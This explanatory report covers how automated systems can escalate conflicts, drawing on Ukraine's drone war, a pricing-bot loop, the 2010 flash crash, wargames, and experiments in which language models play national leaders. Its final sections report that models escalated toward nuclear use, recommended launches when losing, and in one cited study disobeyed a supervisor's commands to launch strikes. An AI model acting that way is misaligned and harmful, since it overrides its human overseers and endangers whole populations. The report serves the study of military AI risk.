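The results are therefore good evidence that losing a scout drone need not start a war, but weak evidence about what a country would do if its drone fleet were collapsing. All the players worked for or had served in one country's military, and they faced a scripted event rather than an opponent who kept attacking. In the RAND wargame, which did involve conflict between forces with autonomous systems, the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation.

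### What operator losses did in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how heavy losses can create demand for autonomy. After Rubicon began hunting drone crews, one brigade reported losing as many as 70% of its operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief. Another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment. DroneXL (2025) repeats the 70% figure from another report, so it is not independent confirmation.

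Both outlets say Rubicon's pressure helped force Ukraine out of Russia's Kursk region. The Foreign Policy Research Institute also says Rubicon's detachments played a key role there. Russia also had large ground forces in the region, including North Korean troops, so it is hard to say how much the drones contributed.

Ukraine can't easily replace the operators. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said when he took office that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million men were evading mobilisation. Front-line units are staffed at 50–60% of full strength, and some at only 30%. Evacuating a wounded soldier can take one to three days, so soldiers now lose limbs to injuries that doctors could once have treated easily.

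Fedorov has said Ukraine needs to remove drone operators from the battlefield. The first step is to let them fly from anywhere in the country, and the final aim is full autonomy. The first step keeps a human check that full autonomy would remove, because a remote pilot can still approve every attack. In late 2025, armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days under remote control, with soldiers reloading them every 48 hours. Ukraine kept people out of those positions without handing the decision to fire to software.

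Remote control does not solve the shortage of skilled people, though, and Russia has a similar problem. Rubicon lowered its standards to grow quickly and took drone teams from ordinary units, which probably weakened those units. Ukraine's elite drone units had earlier done the same to Ukrainian brigades. When pilots are hard to replace, software that lets one person manage several drones is valuable to both armies.

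None of this shows an automated force losing to another. Rubicon relies heavily on crews flying drones by hand, and the brigade that lost 70% of its operators lost them to an enemy with people in control. An army would want to protect its pilots even if its drones were winning. When one automated force loses to another, its operators may all be alive and available, so the argument for no longer requiring their approval would have to be that they are too slow. The Ukrainian evidence suggests that armies short of people will seek more autonomy, but it can't show what a commander does after that autonomy has failed.

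### An experiment on watching your own machines lose

No published experiment seems to have had people watch their own AI-directed force lose and decide what to do, though armed forces may have run one privately. Two RAND wargames with remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles come fairly close in subject, but their purpose was to learn how the vehicles would perform, not how people would react to defeat (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*).

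*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes what is probably the closest experiment on human decisions. In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the American president in an imaginary crisis with China near Taiwan and set rules for a new AI weapon. In the second part of the game, the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. The teams then planned their next move.

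China's behaviour significantly affected the human teams' choices, but what the researchers told them about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training did not. This should worry anyone who expects people to adjust a weapon's limits according to how reliable it is. But the teams were dealing with an accident in a crisis, and their own force was not losing. Their first decisions also had no influence on what happened next.

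A better test would put teams of officers in charge of simulated drone forces, some in a battle they are winning and others in one they are losing. Within each group, the researchers would also randomly vary whether soldiers are at risk as well as machines, and whether the team's commander will be replaced if losses pass a certain level.

Teams could make any of the seven choices, and the researchers would record which they made, how soon, and how many civilian or friendly targets their drones then hit. If prospect theory is right, losing teams should take more risks even when the commander's position is safe. If commanders gamble for resurrection, the increase should be larger when they face replacement. If the restraint in the drone-loss games extends to whole forces, teams that lose only machines should stay cautious even as defeat approaches.

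In a simulation, unlike in a real battle, researchers can rerun the same battle from the moment a team takes manual control, this time leaving the software in charge. Over many reruns, they could measure whether taking over helped.

In an experiment on risk-taking under defeat, the teams must not know when the game will end. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) warns of a "last turn effect", in which players gamble everything at the end because they won't have to live with the consequences. Researchers could mistake this for risk-taking caused by losing.

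The experiment would also need more teams than these studies have used. If 30% of winning teams and 60% of losing teams loosened their drones' limits, the experiment would need about 42 teams in each group, or 84 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is for a single comparison. Lamparth and colleagues used 48 teams, and Lin-Greenberg used seven.

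## How automated responses and swarms can escalate a conflict

Escalation is a rise in the violence, geographic reach or stakes of a conflict. A losing commander who gambles can cause it, but so can two automated systems that keep responding to each other, even if each follows a rule that looks sensible by itself. The clearest documented example comes from online bookselling.

### Two programs and a $23.7 million book

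In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) explains how he worked out the cause of the high prices by watching the two sellers' listings.

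Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed the margin to buy a copy elsewhere if a customer ordered one.

Together the two rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.27, every day. At that rate, a price of $135 would take about 51 days to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93, which came on 18 April. Neither program had an upper limit, so the price kept rising until somebody apparently noticed on 19 April. That day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

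### When retaliation grows and when it dies out

Retaliation can follow the same arithmetic. Say that side A responds to every strike with *a* times as many weapons, and side B with *b* times as many. If A opens with one weapon, B fires *b* and A then fires *ab*. After n exchanges, in each of which both sides respond once, A's strike contains

(*ab*)ⁿ weapons.

The strikes grow if *ab* is greater than 1 and die out if it is less than 1. If the ratios *a* and *b* are both 1.2, an opening strike of one weapon grows to about 80 after 12 exchanges, which takes one minute at five seconds per exchange. If both ratios are 0.8, an opening strike of 100 weapons shrinks to about one after ten exchanges.

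One side's restraint may not stop escalation. Profnath always charged slightly less than its rival, and its price still rose into the millions. If A responds with 10% less than it receives but B responds with 30% more, each full exchange multiplies the strikes by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so they keep growing. A would have to respond with less than 77% of what it receives to reverse this, and it can't work out that figure without knowing B's rule.

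A conflict can also escalate when both sides want to calm it down. Suppose each side intends to respond with 90% of what the other fired, but its sensors count decoys as weapons and overestimate every strike by 25%. Each side then responds with 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 times what the other actually fired, and the product of the two ratios is about 1.27, the same as for the book.

A human check on one side slows both down. If an officer on side A takes ten minutes to approve each response, 12 exchanges take two hours even if B's machines respond at once, because B has nothing to respond to until A fires. But if the officer approves 1.2 times as many weapons every time, the response still reaches 80 weapons, only later. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* warns that keeping people in the loop may only delay escalation if nothing can stop it on all sides. The delay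 is useful only if someone uses it to lower the ratio or call the other government.

A rule might have a ratio above 1 because, according to the Center, the goal of a military AI system is likely to be maximising the chance of winning. In the earlier Lanchester example, the attacker lost far fewer drones by sending them all together than by sending them in two waves. A program told to win the battle with the fewest losses would therefore tend to respond with everything it has, which may be right for the battle but make the crisis much worse.

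### Five seconds in the 2010 flash crash

Automated reactions did far more damage on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of their losses. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, focuses on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

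1. At 2:32 p.m. a large investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. Its program aimed for 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them again, often to one another.
3. This pushed up the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion.
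4. In 14 seconds just before the low point, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
5. By 2:45:28 buyers' standing offers covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.
6. At that moment, the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

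The feedback occurred in step 3, when the selling program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, although much of that trading was other programs passing the same contracts around. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls high-frequency programs the primary drivers of the crash, but in the official account, one firm's large sale set it off and the other programs made it worse.

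CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and that this led to the recovery. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing is consistent with its account.

Other pauses did harm that afternoon. Many trading firms had set their own programs to stop when prices moved too far, and many of those firms then stayed out of the market. With few buyers left, some shares sold for a cent. The pause that helped applied to everyone in that market at once, while firms that paused separately made the market worse for those still trading.

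### Why a war has no exchange

The exchange could impose its pause because every E-mini order went through its computers. It could see the orders running out and stop all the traders at once. After the crash, the stock exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that take a stock offline if its price moves too quickly. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that the exchange triggers these breakers, not the traders. Nobody has that power in a war. Each side sees only what its own sensors pick up, and neither can switch off the other's weapons. An army that pauses on its own may be attacked, and a missile strike can't be cancelled the next day, as some trades can. Governments would have to agree on any equivalent before the fighting starts.

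### Scharre's argument for a flash war

A flash war is fast escalation caused by automated systems reacting to each other before people can intervene. Scharre raised the possibility again in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he compared it to flash crashes in financial markets. He argues that the arms race in speed could end with machines reacting faster than anyone can follow. Rivals don't share their software, so neither can test its own program against the other's, and the two programs may first interact during a crisis. If they interact badly, no outside authority will halt them as an exchange can halt trading.

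Each step is plausible, but the evidence for the whole sequence comes from markets, wargames and reasoning, not from combat. The book and the crash show that interactions between programs can get out of hand. It is much less certain that weapons could repeat their exchanges as quickly as trading programs do. According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, logistics slow down physical war, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. If so, the first flash war might be between computer networks, with weapons joining in later or not at all.

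### Red lines written into software

Escalation doesn't require a steady ratio. It can also go up in steps, if crossing one limit triggers a response that crosses another. Imagine three rules that different officers wrote at different times:

- Country A's software shoots down any drone that comes within 20 kilometres of its ships.
- Country B's software destroys any launcher that shoots down one of its drones.
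- Country A's software attacks the airbase behind any strike on its ships.

When two countries both use automated rules to respond to threats, one drone that strays off course can set off a sequence of responses that ends in an attack on an airbase. Each rule may have looked reasonable to the officer who wrote it, but nobody approved the whole sequence, because no one could see both countries' rules.

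*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes this on a much larger scale. In this scenario, AI systems control fleets of tens of millions of drones that guard borders. Leaders show toughness in negotiations by tightening their red lines and encoding them in the drones. The automated counterattacks are too strong, so each one crosses a more serious red line on the other side. Reversing the process is difficult and makes leaders look weak at home. The fighting eventually spreads and kills almost everyone.

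Critch and Tsimerman present the scenario as something to avoid, not a forecast. Its early steps are more believable than its end, which requires governments all over the world to leave the rules running while their populations die. But the point about negotiations is a good one. A leader who threatens to respond can normally back down if the threat fails. Automating the response makes the threat more credible, but only if the other side knows the response is automatic. A red line kept secret can't deter the other side, but crossing it can still start a fight.

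Johnson, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argues that AI decision support would be fundamentally destabilising if it replaced human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. Those qualities matter most when following the rules would be a mistake. For example, an officer on the ship might guess that a single drone behaving strangely is lost.

### What happened in RAND's wargame

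RAND's 2020 wargame, in which players used autonomy settings to signal resolve, is the best-known attempt to play out such a conflict. It set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where China dominated the region and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. The question was whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed, according to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with Yuna Wong, the lead author. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, gives the sequence of moves:

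1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched.
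3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations, used AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
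6. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board. These were the first deaths.
7. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

The American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had gone on.

RAND attributed the outcome to who made the decisions and who was in danger. Japan and the United States left most decisions to people and put mostly machines at risk, which makes escalation less likely and mistakes less harmful. China let machines make many decisions while its sailors were still on board, which is the most dangerous combination. But the safer approach left Japan and the United States reacting to China, which largely determined when the conflict escalated.

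Wong said that the machines had escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage. Before the game, her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. That was true to some extent for the cargo ship and the aircraft, but she said "it was a different game" after the first deaths.

The game illustrates misunderstanding well, since the Americans could not interpret a blockade that an AI had designed. It also shows how attacks on uncrewed machines can lead to attacks on people. The published sequence of events gives less support to RAND's claim that the speed of autonomous systems also caused inadvertent escalation. The first deaths came after Japan and the United States decided that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, and nothing in the sequence resembles 12 exchanges in a minute. This was also only one game, and different players might have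 ignored the blockade or negotiated after the cargo ship sank.

### Later games with AI on both sides

Researchers have since tested narrower questions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led a fictional nuclear power, Green State, in a crisis with a rival, Purple State, over one of Green's allies. The researchers scripted Purple to escalate in every round, up to conventional strikes on Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases. They randomly split the players into two groups, and only one group knew how advanced Purple's AI was.

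In the first round, this knowledge made no statistically significant difference to the players' choices. More than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves, and nobody relied on military options alone. CSIS treats these results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The experiment had only about 15 players in each group, so it could easily have missed even a large effect. In discussion, players who didn't know how advanced Purple's AI was wanted more diplomatic contact than the other players did, and regarded the uncertainty itself as destabilising. The experiment tested how leaders think about a rival's AI when they have time for discussion, so it provides little evidence about weapons that respond within seconds.

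In 2024 the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a game closer to RAND's. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that it was set six years in the future, with an American carrier group supporting the Philippines against China and large fleets of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft on both sides. The game mainly tested safety rules for such fleets, because some existing rules, such as the duty to keep a lookout at all times, make little sense for them. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should follow new rules even if China did not, because this would at least remove one source of unpredictable behaviour.

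A more recent RAND exercise dealt with a cyberattack of unclear origin in a world where AI controlled robots, drones, and water and power supplies. Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models, but they still disagree about why those models escalate, according to War on the Rocks.

### Machines that are cheap to risk

A government may send a drone where it would not send a pilot. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues regard this partly as an advantage. They argue in *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) that autonomous weapons make a threat more credible, because a country can project force cheaply without mobilising on a large scale. They also warn of new opportunities for unintended escalation.

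Incidents between major powers show both effects. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China detained its crew. In 2023 Russian fighters forced an American MQ-9 drone to crash into the Black Sea. The drone had no crew to rescue or bring home, and the United States did not respond with force.

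This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that the loss of a drone provokes milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. The total danger depends on how many more incidents drones lead to. Suppose there are two incidents a year with crewed aircraft, and each has a 5% chance of leading to serious fighting. The chance that at least one does is just under 10%. If drones cut the risk per incident to 1% but raise the number of incidents to 20, the total rises to 18%. With fewer than about ten drone incidents, the total would be lower than with crewed aircraft. Nobody knows the real figures, but there is good evidence from actual incidents that states take more risks with drones and forgive their loss more easily.

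### Why swarms could reward striking first

Under Lanchester's square law, a surprise attack can give a large advantage. If two equal forces of 100 drones fight to the end, they destroy each other. If one side first destroys 30 enemy drones on the ground, it fights 100 against 70 and has √(100² − 70²), or about 71, drones left at the end. Both sides can do this calculation, so even a government that doesn't want a war may attack because it fears that the other is about to. The economist Thomas Schelling described this mutual fear of surprise attack in 1960.

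A swarm that overwhelms a country's radars and interceptors in the first hour also clears the way for aircraft and missiles. A commander who expects this has a stronger reason to bomb the swarm before it takes off, possibly based on an early and doubtful warning.

The greatest danger would be a swarm that could destroy nuclear weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation uses the term "strategic swarms" for drones so numerous that their effect resembles that of weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear deterrence depends on enough weapons surviving an attack to retaliate. Many countries protect their weapons by moving missile launchers on trucks, and thousands of cheap drones might be able to search the roads and forests for these trucks.

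But a rational attacker should hesitate, because the strike needs near-perfect success. Drones that find and destroy 90 of 100 launchers still leave ten. Even if each launcher independently has a 99% chance of being destroyed, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 survives. Small warheads also can't break open a missile silo, and aerial drones can't reach submarines at sea.

A defender's fear of a swarm attack may matter more than whether the attack would succeed. A government that thinks it could lose most of its launchers within an hour may put them on higher alert, let local commanders fire them, or plan to launch on the first warning. Each of these steps makes an accidental nuclear war more likely, even if no swarm ever attacks. CSIS also warns that an attacker who destroys a rival's sensors and communications to win a conventional fight may trigger an automated retaliation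 system like the Soviet "dead hand".

Autonomy can also help nuclear weapons survive. According to RAND (2020), Russia's Status-6 is a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres per hour and avoid anti-submarine defences by itself. A voyage of 6,000 kilometres would take two and a half days, which is too slow for a surprise attack on launchers but suitable for retaliation, so its owner has less reason to launch in haste. But radio works badly under water, so Russia might be unable to recall the drone after launch, as with a V2U that has no modem.

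On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked aircraft at Russian airbases, including nuclear-capable bombers, with 117 small drones it had smuggled nearby in trucks. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Russia responded with large conventional strikes and did not use nuclear weapons. The attack only partly supports the fear of swarms, because people piloted the drones, the bombers stood in the open, and the rest of Russia's nuclear force, its submarines and land-based missiles, was untouched. It does show that a country without nuclear weapons can threaten some of a nuclear power's forces with cheap drones.

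### Was it a malfunction or an order?

In Lamparth and colleagues' crisis game, the American teams knew that their automatic weapon had misfired, but China's leaders would have known only that American weapons had killed Chinese militiamen.

How they interpreted this would depend heavily on what they already believed. Suppose a foreign missile hits one of your ships. You would expect such a strike with 90% probability if the other government had decided to attack, and with 1% probability, because of a malfunction, if it had not.

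| Chance of a planned attack, before the strike | Chance that the strike was deliberate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (calm period) | 8% |
| 5% (crisis) | 83% |

A government that would recognize an accident in calm times may mistake it for the start of a war during a crisis. An apology doesn't help much, because a government that had attacked on purpose might also blame the software. A hotline would help more if the government whose weapon caused the accident could send evidence, such as its logs, but the evidence could reveal how the weapon works.

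In real incidents so far, people have had time to wait before deciding whether to retaliate. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan without killing anyone. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction, but in August it dismissed three officers for not following procedures, so its first explanation was at best incomplete. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland called the incursion deliberate, while Russia denied targeting it. NATO strengthened its air defences in the east and did not attack Russia.

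Both incidents show that governments can tolerate a good deal of ambiguity. Neither caused the kind of losses that create strong pressure to hit back, and in both cases people decided on the response. India took two days to explain the launch, and a program with a rule to destroy the launch site of any incoming missile would have fired before then.

### Copied designs and more participants

The risks grow as more countries and armed groups acquire these weapons. Iran designed the Shahed, Russia now builds its own version in large numbers, and the United States has developed a drone based on the same design. Software can spread even more easily. Mishra and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI models let smaller states license military tools they could not build, and that open-source models enable terrorist groups and militias to do more harm.

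Every new participant adds possible pairs of opponents. Three countries form three pairs, but ten form 45. If each pair had a 2% chance over some period of an automated clash that escalated, the chance of at least one would be about 6% with three countries and 60% with ten. This example exaggerates the problem, since most pairs of countries have no reason to fight, but the number of possible clashes grows much faster than the number of countries.

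Copied drone designs also make it harder to identify an attacker. If four armies and two militias fly nearly identical drones, the wreckage may not show who launched the attack, and an automatic response could hit the wrong country and draw it into the conflict. The spread of drone designs is well documented, but mistaken retaliation of this kind remains hypothetical.

### What would stop an automated exchange

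Limited weapon stocks cap the damage. If both ratios are 1.2 and each side has 100 weapons, both run out in the tenth exchange, after about 50 seconds. With 1,000 weapons each, the fighting lasts only about half a minute longer but uses ten times as many weapons. Both sides would then face the rest of the crisis without those weapons and might feel more vulnerable than before.

In the 1930s the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races with a similar threshold for runaway growth. In his model, the cost of weapons holds that growth back. Cost is a weaker restraint during a one-minute exchange because the weapons have already been paid for.

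Distance slows escalation much more. A missile flying at 300 metres per second needs about 11 minutes to cross 200 kilometres. If each side waits for the last strike to land before it responds, 12 exchanges take over four hours, which gives leaders time to step in. They lose that time if the software responds to the launch instead of the impact. Five-second exchanges are realistic for cyberattacks, jamming and weapons at very close range, but hardly for missiles fired between distant fleets.

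An automated rule also doesn't have to respond with more force. A ship's gun that shoots only at incoming missiles sends nothing back to the enemy's territory, however often it fires. For offensive weapons, a fixed limit is safer than a carefully chosen ratio because it works whatever the other side's rule is. If A's software may never fire more than ten weapons per response without a person's approval, and B responds with 1.2 times as many, B's strikes level off at 12. An upper limit of $200 would have contained the two booksellers' prices in the same way. But the strikes would continue at that level until someone intervened, so A would also need a limit on the total number of weapons fired.

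Leaders also have to decide whether a clash becomes a wider war. CSIS thinks no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions in a crisis to an algorithm, and that a system trained on past crises would usually predict an outcome other than war, because wars are rare. The second point is less reassuring for software trained on simulated battles, which always involve war. And leaders who keep the final decision may still have to make it after losing ships and sailors in an exchange nobody ordered. The stock market recovered quickly from the 2010 flash crash partly because the companies behind the shares were as sound as before, but a minute of fighting would leave people dead, and the public would want a response.

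The best counterargument is that automated defence can reduce the pressure to retaliate. Suppose each side fires back 1.2 weapons for every one that hits it. If defences stop 90% of each strike, each response is only 0.12 times the size of the strike before it, and the exchange ends almost at once. Stopping just over a sixth of the weapons would be enough to make each strike smaller than the last. The benefit depends on leaders judging an attack by its damage instead of its intent. A government that trusts its defences may also be more willing to provoke its enemy.

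In April 2024, Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel said that it and its allies had stopped 99% of them, using fighter aircraft and missile defences that automate much of the work. Israel waited five days and then carried out a limited strike, to which Iran did not respond. American pressure probably contributed to this restraint, but Israel would have found it much harder to wait if even a third of the missiles had got through.

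## How language models behave in simulated crises

Leaders who have days to respond to an attack, as Israel's did in April 2024, could ask a language model for advice. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text and write answers to questions. The only public evidence of what they might recommend in a crisis comes from experiments in which they play national leaders or their advisers.

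The experiments matter because militaries are starting to use these models to support decisions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, imagine a staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Defence contractors have formed partnerships with AI companies and will probably add their most capable models to existing military tools, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. A model could still write the list of options those people choose from, and automation bias could make them too ready to accept the list.

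The same experiments reveal very little about the software that steers a drone, which turns camera images into steering commands. It doesn't read briefings, and it can't make threats or offer talks. A chatbot's choices in a simulated nuclear crisis have no bearing on whether a drone such as the V2U can tell a tank from a bus.

### How researchers simulate a crisis

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues built one of the best-known simulations in 2024. Elbaum and Panter describe how it works:

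1. The researchers write a scenario. Eight countries have their own histories and aims, and the game begins in peacetime, with an invasion or with a cyberattack.
2. A program sends each country's model a description of the world as that country sees it.
3. Each model chooses from a menu of 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack.
4. A language model works out the consequences and writes a summary, which becomes the starting point for the next day.
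5. The researchers score every action, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack.
6. The game lasts 14 simulated days, and the researchers run it ten times because a model can choose differently each time.

It takes 30 peace offers to cancel out one nuclear attack in the score, so a few extreme choices can dominate the average.

Researchers also have to decide who plays the other side. In Rivera's games, copies of one model played all eight countries. Other researchers have set two different models against each other, written the opponent's moves in advance, or asked a single question with no opponent. Only games with a model on each side show how AI advisers might react to one another.

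### What the 2024 experiments found

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base. All five escalated at first, in no predictable pattern, and none de-escalated during a game. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained to give answers that people rate highly, escalated the most. Fujimoto and Benz report that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. They also report that Xu and colleagues found similar risks in 12 newer models in 2025, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

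Lamparth and colleagues put three OpenAI models and teams of human experts through the same crisis near Taiwan, in separate games. Each model simulated a team of six advisers, usually including their discussion. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

That makes the oldest model, GPT-3.5, look the most human, but the count gives a minor action the same weight as opening fire. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels and to put the AI weapon in fully automatic mode. All three models, however, were more likely than the human teams to hold fire unless fired upon, so they weren't consistently more aggressive than the humans.

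The advisers in the simulated discussions hardly disagreed, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A leader who wants a model to play the dissenter in a staff meeting may therefore get little real dissent. However, developers have since replaced all of these models.

### Payne's nuclear crises between frontier models

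Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed games with a model on each side. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game.

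Payne also built accidents into the simulation. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of being one to three steps more severe than intended, and only the side that took it knew this was an accident.

The table shows how often each model reached three levels in its 14 appearances, with a game against itself counting as two.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Nuclear threat to cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
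|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the first level, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use, in 95% of the games. This figure may somewhat overstate nuclear use, because two of the options above a limited strike are threats, so a model that threatened cities without firing anything would also count.

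All-out war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a lesser choice, a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Gemini's single case was the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war in the tournament.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. Escalation also varied with the pairing of models. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended by the seventh, while GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns and neither side did more than hint at using nuclear weapons. These were single games, but they suggest that testing a model against one opponent may reveal little about how it would behave against another.

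### How deadlines changed GPT-5.2

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine had only the general limit of 40. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in all eight of its appearances with a deadline and in one of its six without. If deadlines made no difference, the chance of a split that lopsided would be about 1 in 330. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because two of the six appearances without a deadline were the two sides of one game.

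GPT-5.2 acted more aggressively under a deadline, but Claude and Gemini hardly changed. On a scale that Payne hid from the models, a return to the starting positions counted as zero and all-out nuclear war as 1,000. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one, while Claude's went from 187 to 198 and Gemini's from 183 to 180. It would therefore be too broad to conclude from these games that deadlines make AI more aggressive.

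GPT-5.2's change in behaviour under a deadline misled its opponents. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight that had one. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the second-to-last turn. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve, and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened its cities. An AI adviser that predicts a rival's actions from its past behaviour could make the same mistake with a human government.

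The deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other wording in them might have caused the change. In one scenario, success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would destroy the regime, and the models were told they must consider all options. But GPT-5.2 also crossed the nuclear threshold in a scenario about a race for mineral deposits, which mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor national survival. In earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, it had de-escalated even when the scenario called for a first strike. The deadline itself probably had an effect, but 21 games are too few to show how large it was.

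A deadline can also produce the "last turn effect" familiar from human wargames, in which players take more risks near the end because the game stops before they face the consequences. A real leader still has to govern after an ultimatum expires.

### What the models did when they were losing

The available actions included eight kinds of concession, from symbolic gestures to surrender. No model chose any of them, however badly it was doing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

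The game's rules partly explain this behavior. A side gained territory by acting more forcefully than its rival, and the game offered no settlement that both could accept, so a concession would mostly have helped the other side win.

Losing did not always lead to nuclear use. GPT-5.2 kept its responses mild as it lost territory in games without a deadline, and went on to lose, but when there was a deadline it escalated as time ran out. It was behind on the last turn of one race for minerals, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won with a limited nuclear strike. In a game about regime survival, it was losing on turn 19 of 20 and ordered several strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. The accident rule turned that choice into all-out nuclear war.

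In a winner-takes-all game, a side that is certain to lose gives up nothing by escalating, like the leader in the earlier example who falls from office after any serious defeat and therefore fights on. This may be why the models escalated. The games don't show whether they would take the same gamble if a narrow defeat were much better than a ruined country.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) isolated the effect of losing on whether models recommend a nuclear launch. Nine models, including GPT-5.2 and the newer Claude Opus 4.6, advised a country called Alpha on the final round of a contest over a resource. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds so that Alpha was losing, level or winning. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. Each model answered 30 times in each position. For five of the models, the table gives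 the share of English answers that recommended a launch.

| Model | Alpha is losing | Alpha is level | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
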